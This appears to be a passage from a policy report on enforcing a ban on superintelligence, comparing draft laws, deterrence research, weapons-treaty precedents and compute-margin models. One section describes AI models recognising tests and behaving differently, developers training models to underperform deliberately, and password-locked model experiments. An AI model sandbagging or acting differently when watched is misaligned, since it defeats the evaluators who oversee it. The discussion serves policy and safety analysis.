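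The table compares this case with three others. It considers only the MIRI draft's compute cap, not its research ban.

| System | MIRI compute cap | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model of late 2026 | Training banned | Probably not superintelligence, but improving it risks prosecution | Further development paused; possibly superintelligence |
| Superintelligence trained with under 10^22 FLOP | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
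| Small model trained to hack without human direction | Allowed | Deliberately improving its hacking is a crime | Unclear |
| Poker program that bluffs | Allowed | Allowed | Banned, if the capacity to deceive humans is enough |

A ban that covers precursor skills could catch the small hacking model. That model may be useless at everything else, so a test of general ability would miss it, as would any compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary research.

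As the poker program shows, a list of abilities can easily cover something harmless, and the British draft has similar problems. A security firm that trains a model to find holes in its clients' networks is deliberately improving a precursor skill, and its good intentions are no defence. A trading program that controls a fund's money without human direction may have the financial skill. The draft's examples of dangerous technology include vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm", and every lorry fits that description. A student whose laptop automatically searches for better designs for a small neural network might be automating AI research, because nobody approves each design in advance.

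A sensible court would probably acquit the student, and the draft gives it some grounds for that. A skill counts as a precursor only if progress in it reasonably indicates that superintelligence is near, and automated research must be "substantial". But the draft has no exemption for small systems. Adding one would be risky, since a system trained with little compute could be what the ban is meant to stop.

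The definition could also cover British weapons, because an AI system that could direct drones well enough to defeat a foreign army might also be able to defeat Britain's own. The prohibition binds the Crown, so it applies to the government.

Inspectors would still have to find any system the law covers, and their new power to enter premises would not extend to private homes.

### Does a ban defined by outcome come too late?

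A year before the two bills appeared, a lawyer who had worked for multinational technology companies argued that many proposed bans would fail because they defined the banned AI by its outcome. If a law bans AI that causes human extinction, nobody can show that a system falls under it until people are dying. The law has to apply earlier, to the abilities that make the disaster possible.

She accepted that ordinary law uses vague terms. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter does a terrible injustice, but society survives it. She also expected a ban to follow the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits selling or using certain systems but not building them, and enforces this mainly through fines. Companies would then treat the ban as they treat tax law, obeying its wording while defeating most of its purpose, and a ban on superintelligence that companies mostly avoided would be worthless.

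Her remedy was to ban precisely defined precursors and make developers strictly liable, meaning liable whether or not they intended or foresaw the result. European manufacturers are already liable for defective products even if they took every care. She cited nuclear agreements as a model of precision, with figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The precursors she suggested for AI, purely as illustrations, were the abilities to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale and deceive systematically.

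The nuclear figures are less like bans than she implied. International inspectors assume that roughly eight kilograms could make one bomb, and they use that figure to plan their checks, but countries may own far more. The missile figures come from an informal export arrangement. Still, both sets of figures show that inspectors can use a number to decide when to start worrying, which they can't do with the word "extinction".

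Several readers disagreed with her. One pointed out that most serious proposals limit compute or chips and don't define AI by its outcome. She conceded that she had overstated the point and had mainly meant campaigners' slogans. Another thought campaigners could leave the details to legislators. The US assault weapons ban had a simple name, but its text listed particular models and features and limited magazines to ten rounds.

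That example also weakens her argument, because it shows that a precise rule can target the wrong thing. A third reader argued that much of the assault weapons ban concerned whether a gun looked military, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. This reader wanted governments to list forbidden activities and also forbid any new route to superintelligence. She replied that company lawyers would study whatever wording governments signed and look for a way around it.

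Others answered that courts and tax authorities already apply broad standards. Her own comparison with tax partly supports them. Since 2013, British law has let the tax authority cancel the benefit of an abusive scheme, even one that follows the letter of the rules, if nobody could reasonably regard the scheme as reasonable. Companies still avoid tax, but a clever reading of the rules no longer guarantees success. However, the tax authority can recover the money years later, whereas a court that took years to decide whether a system was superintelligence might rule too late.

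One reader suggested starting with a definition that is too broad and narrowing it as researchers learn more. That order seems better, because a mistaken ban is easier to reverse than the creation of a superintelligence. In the meantime, the broad definition would burden people like the security firm and the student.

### How far the British draft meets the objection

The British draft addresses her objection about timing because its main definition covers any system able to cause serious damage, even if it hasn't caused any. The offences of improving precursor skills and automating research apply even earlier, and an emergency direction requires no offence. The draft also addresses her worry that companies would treat fines as a business expense, because directors could face life imprisonment.

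The draft is much less precise than she wanted. It names the four skills but sets no level for any of them. An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase, and companies could easily find experts who disagreed. The Home Secretary may set test scores as thresholds, but courts would treat them as evidence, not proof, so a company could not protect itself from prosecution by training a model to score just below a threshold. But a company that wanted to obey the law would not know exactly where the legal limit was. Tests also may not be able to establish what a model can do.

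ControlAI's draft mostly avoids strict liability. The gravest offences require intent or recklessness, though the presumption of risk makes recklessness easier to prove. The duty to take precautions comes closest to strict liability, because a developer who fails to take them without a reasonable excuse can be fined even if no dangerous skill emerges. This division seems fair, since few people would accept a life sentence for someone who had taken every reasonable care, and fines for skipping required safeguards are ordinary regulation. The draft attaches the fine to the wrong subsection, which is easy to correct but is the kind of error a company's lawyers would look for.

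Two of the lawyer's three suggested precursors, acquiring resources and deceiving people, resemble skills on the British list. The list omits the third, a system's ability to copy itself without help, so the Home Secretary would have to add it. A system with this ability might survive a suspension notice.

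## Punishing violations after detection: three precedents

Under the British and American bills, violators would face prison and ruinous fines. A ban would need such penalties because inspectors cannot find every hidden cluster, and the threat of punishment can deter people whose chips nobody has located.

### How large a threat has to be

In the simplest model of deterrence, a threat works when

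*pS* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *S* is what the punishment costs the violator and *G* is the gain the violator expects. Doubling the chance has the same effect in this formula as doubling the punishment, but real offenders respond much more to the chance. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached that conclusion in a 2013 review of the research. He later refined it, as Nagin, in *Deterrence*, explains: what deters people is the certainty of being caught, rather than the severity of what follows.

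Several of the studies he relies on compare groups facing different penalties. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on homicide. In Florida, offending barely fell when young people turned 18 and could be punished as adults. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. They were arrested about 20 per cent less often than a similar group with one such conviction, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have. By contrast, threatening people with a short and almost certain spell in jail was very effective at getting them to pay overdue fines.

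These studies concern ordinary offenders, who differ from AI companies. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department's research institute (NIJ), attributes the weak effect of long sentences partly to criminals knowing little about the penalties. A company's lawyers would know the penalties exactly, so the company might behave more as the formula predicts. Another of Nagin's explanations, that people can lose friends and standing from an arrest alone, whatever sentence follows, applies to executives at least as well as to burglars.

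### Being caught in time

The police can arrest a murderer ten years after the crime, and a court can still punish him. With superintelligence, the probability of punishment, *p*, can include only the chance of catching violators before they finish the system. Afterwards, everyone may be dead, or the system's owners may be too powerful for any court to punish.

Suppose a firm has a worldwide turnover of £20 billion, so the largest basic fine under the British draft is £2 billion. If the firm has a 30 per cent chance of being caught in time, the expected fine is £0.6 billion, which deters it only from gains smaller than that. The court would also confiscate the system, so a firm caught in time would gain nothing. The condition then becomes *pS* > (1 − *p*)*G*, where *G* is now the gain from success, and the fine deters gains of less than about £0.86 billion.

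A working superintelligence would be worth far more. To deter a firm that expected to make £100 billion from it, the same fine and confiscation would require a 98 per cent chance of detection. If the chance stayed at 30 per cent, the fine would have to be £233 billion, which is almost twelve times the firm's turnover and more than any court could collect.

Prison changes the calculation because a company can pay an employee's fine but cannot serve her sentence. Most employees also receive only a small part of the gain. If an engineer expects £5 million from a successful project and faces the same 30 per cent risk, prison deters her if she would give up more than £11.7 million to avoid it, as many people would. A founder who expects £10 billion would have to value his freedom at £23 billion. The threat therefore works much better on staff than on founders, but founders need staff to do the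 work.

ControlAI's draft extends liability to individuals who are partly responsible for someone else's offence, but allows defences based on what they intended and could reasonably have known. Judges would have to consider whether an offender cooperated with the authorities, which gives a worried engineer a reason to confess before her colleagues do. Nagin's findings suggest that a real chance of ten years in prison would deter her more than a remote chance of a life sentence.

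Some people would still break the ban. Anyone who expected superintelligence to kill them would have little reason to build it, so the likely violators are people who think they can control it. They may also believe that it will cure every disease, or that someone worse will build it first, and so may consider it worth risking prison. Staff on a government's secret project would have even less to fear, because the state that employs them also runs the courts.

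### Chemical weapons: a broad ban and an unused power

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans chemicals by purpose rather than by list. According to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has a permitted purpose for it and holds a type and quantity suited to that purpose. Putting chlorine in a bomb is illegal, for example, even though waterworks may use it. The convention's lists identify chemicals for inspectors to monitor. A new nerve agent is therefore illegal from the day someone invents it, even if governments take years to list it.

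A ban on superintelligence could use the same arrangement, with a broad prohibition and a shorter list of warning signs that officials update as the field changes. The test of purpose would be less useful, because superintelligence could be just as dangerous if its builders meant well. Quantity would not help much either. A factory with twenty tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient and no customers is suspicious, but sixteen AI chips are consistent with almost any legitimate purpose.

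The convention also gives each member the right to demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host cannot refuse. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes the procedure. The host learns which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they land. It can then propose a different boundary for the inspection. If the two sides have not agreed after 24 hours, the host takes the inspectors to its own boundary, which becomes final if they still disagree 72 hours later. The host may also remove sensitive papers and equipment.

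Those negotiations can take four days. A chemical factory is hard to hide in that time, but someone could drive sixteen H100s to another country. An AI treaty would need inspectors who could enter within hours and seize computers before anyone wiped them.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. One reason is that a request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Laura Holgate, a former American official, similarly worried that if inspectors went to Syria and found nothing, Russia would use the visit to discredit them. The longer states go without using their right to request an inspection, the more hostile the first request will seem. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring a certain number of short-notice inspections each year, some at sites chosen at random, so that an inspection would not imply guilt.

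### What happened in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed about 1,400 people. It declared a chemical weapons programme. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* says the programme was thought to have been eliminated by 2016. But the government had kept some weapons and went on using them.

In April 2017 the Syrian government killed more than 80 people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 missiles at the air base it believed the attack came from, but aircraft were taking off from the base again within hours. Exactly a year after that strike, Syrian forces dropped chlorine on Douma, killing about 43 people. The punishment was quick and violent, but it did not deter the government. President Assad was fighting a civil war he might have lost, so he probably thought he had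 more to gain from the weapons than to fear from a missile strike. A state that believed its survival depended on superintelligence might reason the same way.

After the Douma attack the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites, including the Barzah research centre, where inspectors had found nothing suspicious on two visits the previous year. Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection there instead. An inspection might have produced evidence, though the record of the ordinary inspections is discouraging. Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first visit, after postponing it over "security concerns", and the inspectors did not see every area.

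In July 2020 the inspectorate's executive council received its finding that Syria was responsible for attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the first time the inspectorate had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

Inspectors found the hidden weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026, with the new government's help, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press (2026). Syria had originally declared 26 locations, and the inspectors suspected about 100 more. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). The new authorities also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.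 By August, the inspectors had verified that 42 of the bombs had been destroyed (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

The inspectors never accepted Syria's chemical weapons declaration as complete, but for about twelve years they could not find the missing weapons, even though an aerial bomb is much harder to hide than a hard drive. Inspectors enforcing a treaty against superintelligence could easily end up in the same position, with good reason to believe that a state was cheating but no idea which building to search.

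### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

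The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. The new work took place under Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research. It employed 50,000 people at 52 sites, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. In 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western governments suspected a breach but could not prove one, according to the National Security Archive.

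Defectors exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in October 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Soviet leaders still denied it. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes documents in which they debated the cover-up while rebuffing British and American protests. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted to President Bush that the accusations were true, and a second senior defector, Ken Alibek, supplied further details. By then the Soviet Union had been breaking the treaty for almost twenty years.

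Biopreparat is a reason not to rely on insiders to report violations by a closed state. In the earlier example of a secret AI project, each person who knew about it had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any year. Most of Biopreparat's staff may not have known its purpose, but FAS counts at least 1,000 experts on deadly pathogens, who presumably did. If 1,000 people knew for the sixteen years before Pasechnik left, one senior defector in that time is a rate of about 1 in 16,000 per person per year. At that rate, a project of 300 people would have about a 2 per cent chance of being reported within a year, instead of the 95 per cent in the earlier example.

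The true rate may have been higher, since other people could have passed on information that governments never made public. Soviet scientists could also hardly leave the country, and nobody had promised them the rewards and asylum that an AI treaty could offer. Even so, a state as closed as the Soviet Union seems to have little reason to expect to be caught in time.

### He Jiankui: prison after the event

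He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born from the embryos in the autumn of 2018. Chinese rules already prohibited the procedure but set no criminal penalty for it. The news broke on 25 November, when a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found the trial in an online registry and He Jiankui released videos announcing the births.

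Several foreign scientists had known something earlier. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email that April. Mello replied that he disapproved and did not want to hear more, but he stayed on as an adviser. Nobody who knew alerted the authorities in time, although these people lived in open societies and risked little by speaking up.

In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. By then a third child with edited genes had been born to another couple. China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

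The field largely held back afterwards. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to implant edited embryos, but his government called this premature and he did not go ahead. By late 2025 nobody else was known to have produced a gene-edited baby, but interest had returned. At least two American start-ups were working towards the technique, one of them with about $30 million from investors. They said they would establish its safety first. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and went back to research.

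His sentence may have deterred others, but they also had other reasons not to repeat the experiment. Most scientists disapproved of it, the editing was unreliable, and parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. Nobody had yet made money from edited babies either. The start-ups have a commercial motive, so they will be a better test of whether punishment deters people.

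Punishing He Jiankui could not undo what he had done to three children, but it could still protect others, because the harm was limited and the courts survived. Superintelligence might do so much damage that punishment could no longer protect anyone. Punishment therefore makes most sense for lesser violations, such as an illegal training run that produces a dangerous but controllable model. Prosecuting these would show others that the authorities can find violators while there is still time to stop them. This is a strong argument for making precursors to superintelligence illegal, as both bills do, even though their definitions are crude.

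### Can the AI itself reveal a breach?

If a treaty froze both computing power and research, AI systems should stop improving, so Scher suggests that inspectors test models for unexplained gains. A company whose new model suddenly solves problems that its predecessor could not may have used a forbidden method or exceeded its compute limit.

A jump in scores can also have an innocent cause, such as better instructions, new software tools around the model or test questions that leaked into its training data. Researchers can't yet reliably predict how capable a model should be from the computing power and data that went into it, so inspectors would not know which jumps were unexplained. Suppose one company in a hundred is cheating, and a test flags 80 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest companies. Only about one in seven flagged companies would be guilty. A flag would justify checking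 a company's training records, but it would be far too weak for a conviction. Scher would also treat test scores only as a reason to investigate.

Low scores are even harder to interpret. If a model fails to write a working attack on a computer network, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. An inspector can therefore prove that a model is above a legal threshold, by getting it to write such an attack, but not that it is below one.

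Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently. Scher cites two *system cards* (developers' published reports on their models' abilities and risks) from 2026, one from Anthropic for Claude Mythos Preview and one from Meta's superintelligence laboratory. He concludes that the field has no testing methods that remain reliable with such models. A dishonest developer could make testing even less reliable by training a model to fail on purpose.

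Further training can sometimes expose a model's hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to bring back the hidden skill without the password. Inspectors could do the same if they had the model's weights, but the models in the experiment were not trying to resist. A more capable model might work out what the inspectors were doing.

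All of these tests require access to a model, so they suit companies that sell their systems to the public or to other businesses. They might also catch a violator who used a secret discovery to improve a commercial product. A covert project would keep its models secret, but using them might still reveal the project, for example through a run of improbable profits in financial markets or break-ins that no known hacking group could manage. By then its AI would already be very capable, and there might be little time left to respond.

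### Sabotage between states

No court can imprison the leaders of a nuclear-armed state, so other governments would have to deter such a state themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI before it can succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

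Rivals would respond first by spying on the project, then by covertly interfering with its training runs, perhaps through employees they had recruited. If that failed, they could openly attack its power supply or cooling systems with malicious software, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. They think the threat of sabotage already exists, since any large project is vulnerable to it, and that governments should make the threat explicit and predictable.

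Sabotage has advantages over a criminal penalty. A government can use it before the system is finished, and can act on intelligence that would not be enough for a conviction. It also requires no treaty and little trust. Sabotage has worked before, at least for a while. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 by making them spin at the wrong speeds.

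Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that a missile launch is unmistakable but progress towards superintelligence is not, so states would not know when to strike. They also could not be sure that an attack would do more than delay the project. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND raised similar doubts that year and warned about escalation. If China bombed a data centre in Texas, the United States would probably retaliate, and a threat that risks a major war is hard to believe. In an article with Adam Khoja, Hendrycks replied that deterrence does not need a perfectly clear red line and is still the best option.

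The dispute mostly concerns giant data centres, where the case for MAIM is strongest. A rival can see such a site by satellite, and replacing it could take years and tens of billions of dollars. Sixteen H100s, by contrast, cost roughly half a million dollars. Someone who lost them to sabotage could buy or rent others, restore a backup and carry on within weeks.

The saboteur would also have to find the clusters first, and the world's untraced chips could form more than 60,000 such clusters, by the estimate given earlier. Stuxnet's designers knew which plant they were attacking and what equipment it contained. A saboteur who knows only that a project exists somewhere in a country of a billion people cannot choose a target. Bombing known data centres in revenge would punish the government but leave the hidden project running.

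That leaves the threat of punishing the whole country, with sanctions or worse. This threat could give governments a strong reason to police their own territory, including private groups they might otherwise ignore. But a government cannot reliably prevent what it cannot detect, and threatening it adds little once it is already doing its best. The accuser would also need to know where the project was based, which might be impossible to establish if a few rented chips were in one country, the weights in another and the operators in a third.

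### A promise that a future AI might keep

Manheim (October 2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests a penalty for the period after a superintelligence is completed, when ordinary punishment fails. Companies and countries would publicly agree in advance that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained, and the superintelligence would impose the penalty. If it shares human values and knows that people widely endorsed the agreement, it may refuse to reward its creators for breaking it, or punish them. A well-publicised agreement would probably end up in its training data, where the creators would find it hard to hide.

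The threat would apply however few chips the violator used, even if nobody detected the project in time. Suppose the AI would take from its creators three times what they stood to gain. They would expect to lose overall if they thought the chance of this was more than one in four.

They might well put the chance lower than that. Anyone willing to break the ban would try to build a system that obeyed them and ignored everyone else's agreements. Manheim answers that such a system would be untrustworthy and therefore disastrous for its creators too. That may be true, but the people he needs to deter are those confident enough in their own methods to disbelieve it. A superintelligence with good values might also decide that punishing people serves no purpose once the danger has passed. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally". It would take almost no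 effort to make, but the rules themselves would still have to be negotiated.

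## What the cases share and which combinations could last

Governments and scientists have tried many times to hold back dangerous knowledge. The table compares eleven attempts.

| What was controlled | Physical bottleneck | People involved | Gain from cheating | How violations came to light | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939–45 | Uranium, reactors | Two groups in 1939, a few laboratories by 1940 | Credit and funding | Open publication | Failed within three months in 1939; held from 1940 to the war's end |
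| American nuclear secrets | Fissile material | Thousands | A bomb | Codebreaking, publication | Still law after 80 years; the Soviet Union had a bomb after three |
| Soviet weapons scientists | Reactors, enrichment plants | 30,000 to 75,000 senior staff | Foreign pay | Police at an airport, press interviews | Over 40 years; few known departures since |
| Cryptography | None | A few dozen researchers, later an industry | Credit, then sales | Open publication | Until 2000, with many gaps |
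| Gene splicing, 1974 | A laboratory | A small field | Credit | None known | Seven months |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | A secure laboratory | 39 signatories | Careers | None known | One year |
| Mirror life | Nobody can make it yet | A few groups | Very little | None known | Two years so far |
| Gene-edited babies | A fertility clinic | Small teams | Fame | A reporter, the scientist's own videos | Broken in 2018; no other team is known to have followed |
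| Chemical weapons in Syria | Factories, ingredients | One government | Survival in a civil war | Attacks, then the government's fall | Broken from the start |
| Soviet germ weapons | Laboratories, factories | 50,000 | A secret arsenal | Defectors | Broken for almost 20 years |
| AI training beyond GPT-4, 2023 | Chips | A few companies | A market | Companies continued openly | Never |

Cryptography is the only case without a physical bottleneck, so it is the closest to AI after compute limits stop working. The controls on cryptography failed once companies wanted to sell encryption.

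The gain from cheating predicts the outcome better than the number of people involved does. In 1939, two laboratories could not agree to withhold their fission results. The Soviet germ weapons programme employed 50,000 people, yet no senior insider exposed it until 1989. Biologists kept to their research pauses when they gave up little by doing so. A bottleneck helps only if someone can keep the violator from using it, and in Syria and the Soviet Union the violator owned the factories.

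Each of these violations first came to light through a publication, a defector, a broken code or a lost war, rather than through inspectors. A secret superintelligence project would have no reason to publish, and its system might be finished before its government fell.

The wartime censorship of fission papers is an exception to the pattern. It held for about five years, even though it had no legal force and physicists gave up credit for important discoveries. The physicists shared a fear of Germany, and a few journals handled nearly all the papers. Nuclear weapons are another exception. The gain from having them is enormous, but only nine countries have them, mainly because fissile material is scarce.

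Eleven cases are too few to separate these causes. The table also leaves out any violation that nobody has discovered.

### How long the compute margin might last

A forbidden system needs a hundred times as much computing power as a hidden cluster can supply. At the historical rate of progress, that gap would close in 4.2 years. With fewer researchers, it should take longer.

Scher guesses that 1 to 10 per cent of research effort would survive criminalisation. He reasons that people and companies usually obey the law and that investors would withdraw, but adds that the figure depends on how credible enforcement is. Past cases offer little help in checking his guess, because nearly everyone complied with the biologists' pauses but no leading company complied with the AI letter of 2023.

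With a term for sudden discoveries added to the earlier model, the margin lasts

*t* = ln(100/*J*) / (*E*^λ ln 3) years,

where *J* is the size of any sudden jump in efficiency (1 if there is none). As before, *E* is the surviving share of effort and λ is how strongly progress responds to it.

| How progress responds to effort | 10% of effort survives | 10% survives, with one 7.2-fold jump | 1% survives |
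|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 42 years | 24 years | 419 years |
| As the square root (λ = 0.5) | 13 years | 7.6 years | 42 years |
| More weakly (λ = 0.4) | 11 years | 6 years | 26 years |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. If algorithms before the ban had been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, every figure would be about half as large.

The results depend most on λ, and there is little evidence for its value. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on a study of the chess program Stockfish, the case with by far the best data available. That study estimated the exponent for human labour at around 0.4. If AI research is similar, a tenfold cut in effort multiplies the margin by only two and a half.

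The cut may also be less drastic than it sounds. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, cutting effort to a tenth returns it to its level of less than three years earlier, and cutting it to a hundredth takes it back five and a half years, when algorithms were already improving quickly.

That may be because extra researchers add little, in which case removing them would also do little to slow progress. Or ideas may keep getting harder to find, so that the field needed ever more people just to maintain its pace. In that case, progress would slow even if governments only stopped the field from growing.

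*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of the returns to research effort, *r*, that bear on the second explanation. In a common version of the model, each doubling of all the research ever done doubles efficiency *r* times. Central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If total research had been growing as fast as OpenAI's staff and then continued at a constant yearly level, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take 12 to 53 years, or ten times as long with a tenth of the effort. This is much more encouraging than the table, but it assumes that all past progress came from researchers and none from the growing supply of chips for their experiments.

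A sudden discovery uses up more years of the margin under a successful ban than without one. A 7.2-fold jump, the lowest estimate for the transformer, uses up 1.8 years at the old pace of research but 18 years at a tenth of that pace. Two such jumps would leave six of the 42 years, and one 77-fold jump, the highest estimate, would leave about two. A ban should also make jumps rarer, but perhaps not ten times rarer, since a small team can produce one, as the eight people who wrote the transformer paper did.

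AI systems could also replace the researchers lost to a ban. If a ban cut research effort to a tenth and AI agents in hidden projects then restored it to its old level over five years, the margin would last about seven years instead of 42, with λ = 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. A covert project would have far fewer chips, and its agents would be short of compute for experiments, so seven years may be too pessimistic.

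### After the margin has gone

Once a hidden cluster can train the forbidden system, the ban's survival depends on how many groups try and how likely each is to succeed. Suppose 20 capable groups each have a 0.5 per cent chance of success in any year. The chance that none has succeeded after *t* years is 0.995^(20*t*), which is 37 per cent after ten years and 5 per cent after thirty. To give the ban a 90 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, the authorities would have to reduce each group's yearly chance from one in 200 to about one in 5,700.

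Both inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that the groups' chances are independent and constant. Those chances would probably rise as algorithms improved and leaked. But they would also be linked, because nobody knows whether a small cluster can produce superintelligence at all. If there is an even chance that it can't, and each group has a 1 per cent chance a year if it can, the average is still 0.5 per cent. The ban's chance of lasting thirty years is then 50 per cent instead of 5. Nearly all of that 50 per cent comes from the possibility that superintelligence always needs large data centres, and enforcement contributes almost nothing.

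### A research ban with residual chip control

Governments can keep controlling new chips after the existing hidden ones become dangerous, because only a few factories make chips. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* describes chips that would stop working unless the authorities kept renewing a licence, and that would connect only to approved chips. The hidden stock would then shrink as old chips failed. By one estimate, about a million AI chips would remain untraced. If a fifth of them failed each year (a rate made up for illustration), about 107,000 would be left after ten years, still enough for 6,700 clusters of sixteen.

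Chip control may also slow research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experiments that need compute. On that assumption, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper notes that the assumption is contestable, and Barnett found evidence against it: half of past innovations needed fewer than eight H100s.

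A stricter version would dismantle the chips and the factories. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence, which would give others time to intervene. They decided against this version because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

A research ban with chip control does not cover a project that already has enough chips. It would also fail if someone discovered a method that ran on ordinary computers, since no government could license or retire all of those. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and sorts them by how easily governments could recover. Barnett considers algorithmic progress and new paradigms almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments could strengthen weak deterrence or overcome a refusal to accept inspectors.

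### Monitoring people, with a ban on automated research

A ban on automated AI research, such as the one in the British bill, would make monitoring people more effective, because a covert project would still need scarce experts and recruiting them might expose it.

This approach fails if a model able to do the research already exists outside official control. Barnett points out that a developer who deletes such a model cannot prove to a rival government that no copy survives. He therefore lists both creating and releasing such models among the developments that are almost impossible to undo.

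The time to prevent them may be short. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. This combination also does not cover anyone who only runs a leaked algorithm.

### A capability law backed by international deterrence

Keep the Future Human says that better algorithms may eventually make compute limits irrelevant and force governments to rely on rules based on what AI systems can do. Deterrence between states would help enforce these rules against governments that no court can punish, but neither the rules nor deterrence helps unless someone discovers the violation in time.

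Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how quickly that time could shrink. In his model, a leading country and a rival six months behind it both pause. If the rival secretly resumes at once, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which is still paused. But both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so if the rival resumed after two years, it would need only 5.7 months.

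The shorter this window, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Monitoring would have to detect cheating at a rate of at least ξ/*w* a month, where *w* is the window in months and ξ measures how tempting cheating is. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, both conditions hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

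Gan invented the payoffs for illustration. A treaty that stopped the growth of compute would remove the cause of the shrinking window, but without compute limits, both chips and algorithms would shorten it.

Even successful deterrence gives weak protection in this model. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to deter the rival would catch only 32 per cent of breaches in time. The most monitoring that both countries would be willing to pay for would catch 49 per cent. Those odds may be enough to deter a calculating government, but a reckless one that cheated anyway would have about an even chance of success even at the higher level of monitoring.

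A capability law with deterrence does not protect against small hidden projects or governments that misjudge the odds. It seems the weakest of these combinations on its own, because it does not slow the fall in the computing power needed to build superintelligence. A research ban with chip control seems the strongest if it starts early, because it slows that fall and reduces the stock of hidden chips. Adding a ban on automated research would close its most likely loophole. None of these combinations protects against a small group that already has the chips and a capable model and wants to use them.

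### Buying time

Many supporters of a ban would be satisfied if it lasted long enough for people to use the time well. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve. They concede that the agreement may not last that long. Leaders might then have to weigh the risk that a covert project would succeed against the risk of building superintelligence themselves.

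Some supporters, including Yudkowsky and Soares, also want time to make people more intelligent so that they are better able to work on the problem. If that meant selecting or editing embryos, the children would need about 25 years to grow up and train, so even the 13-year margin would be far too short.

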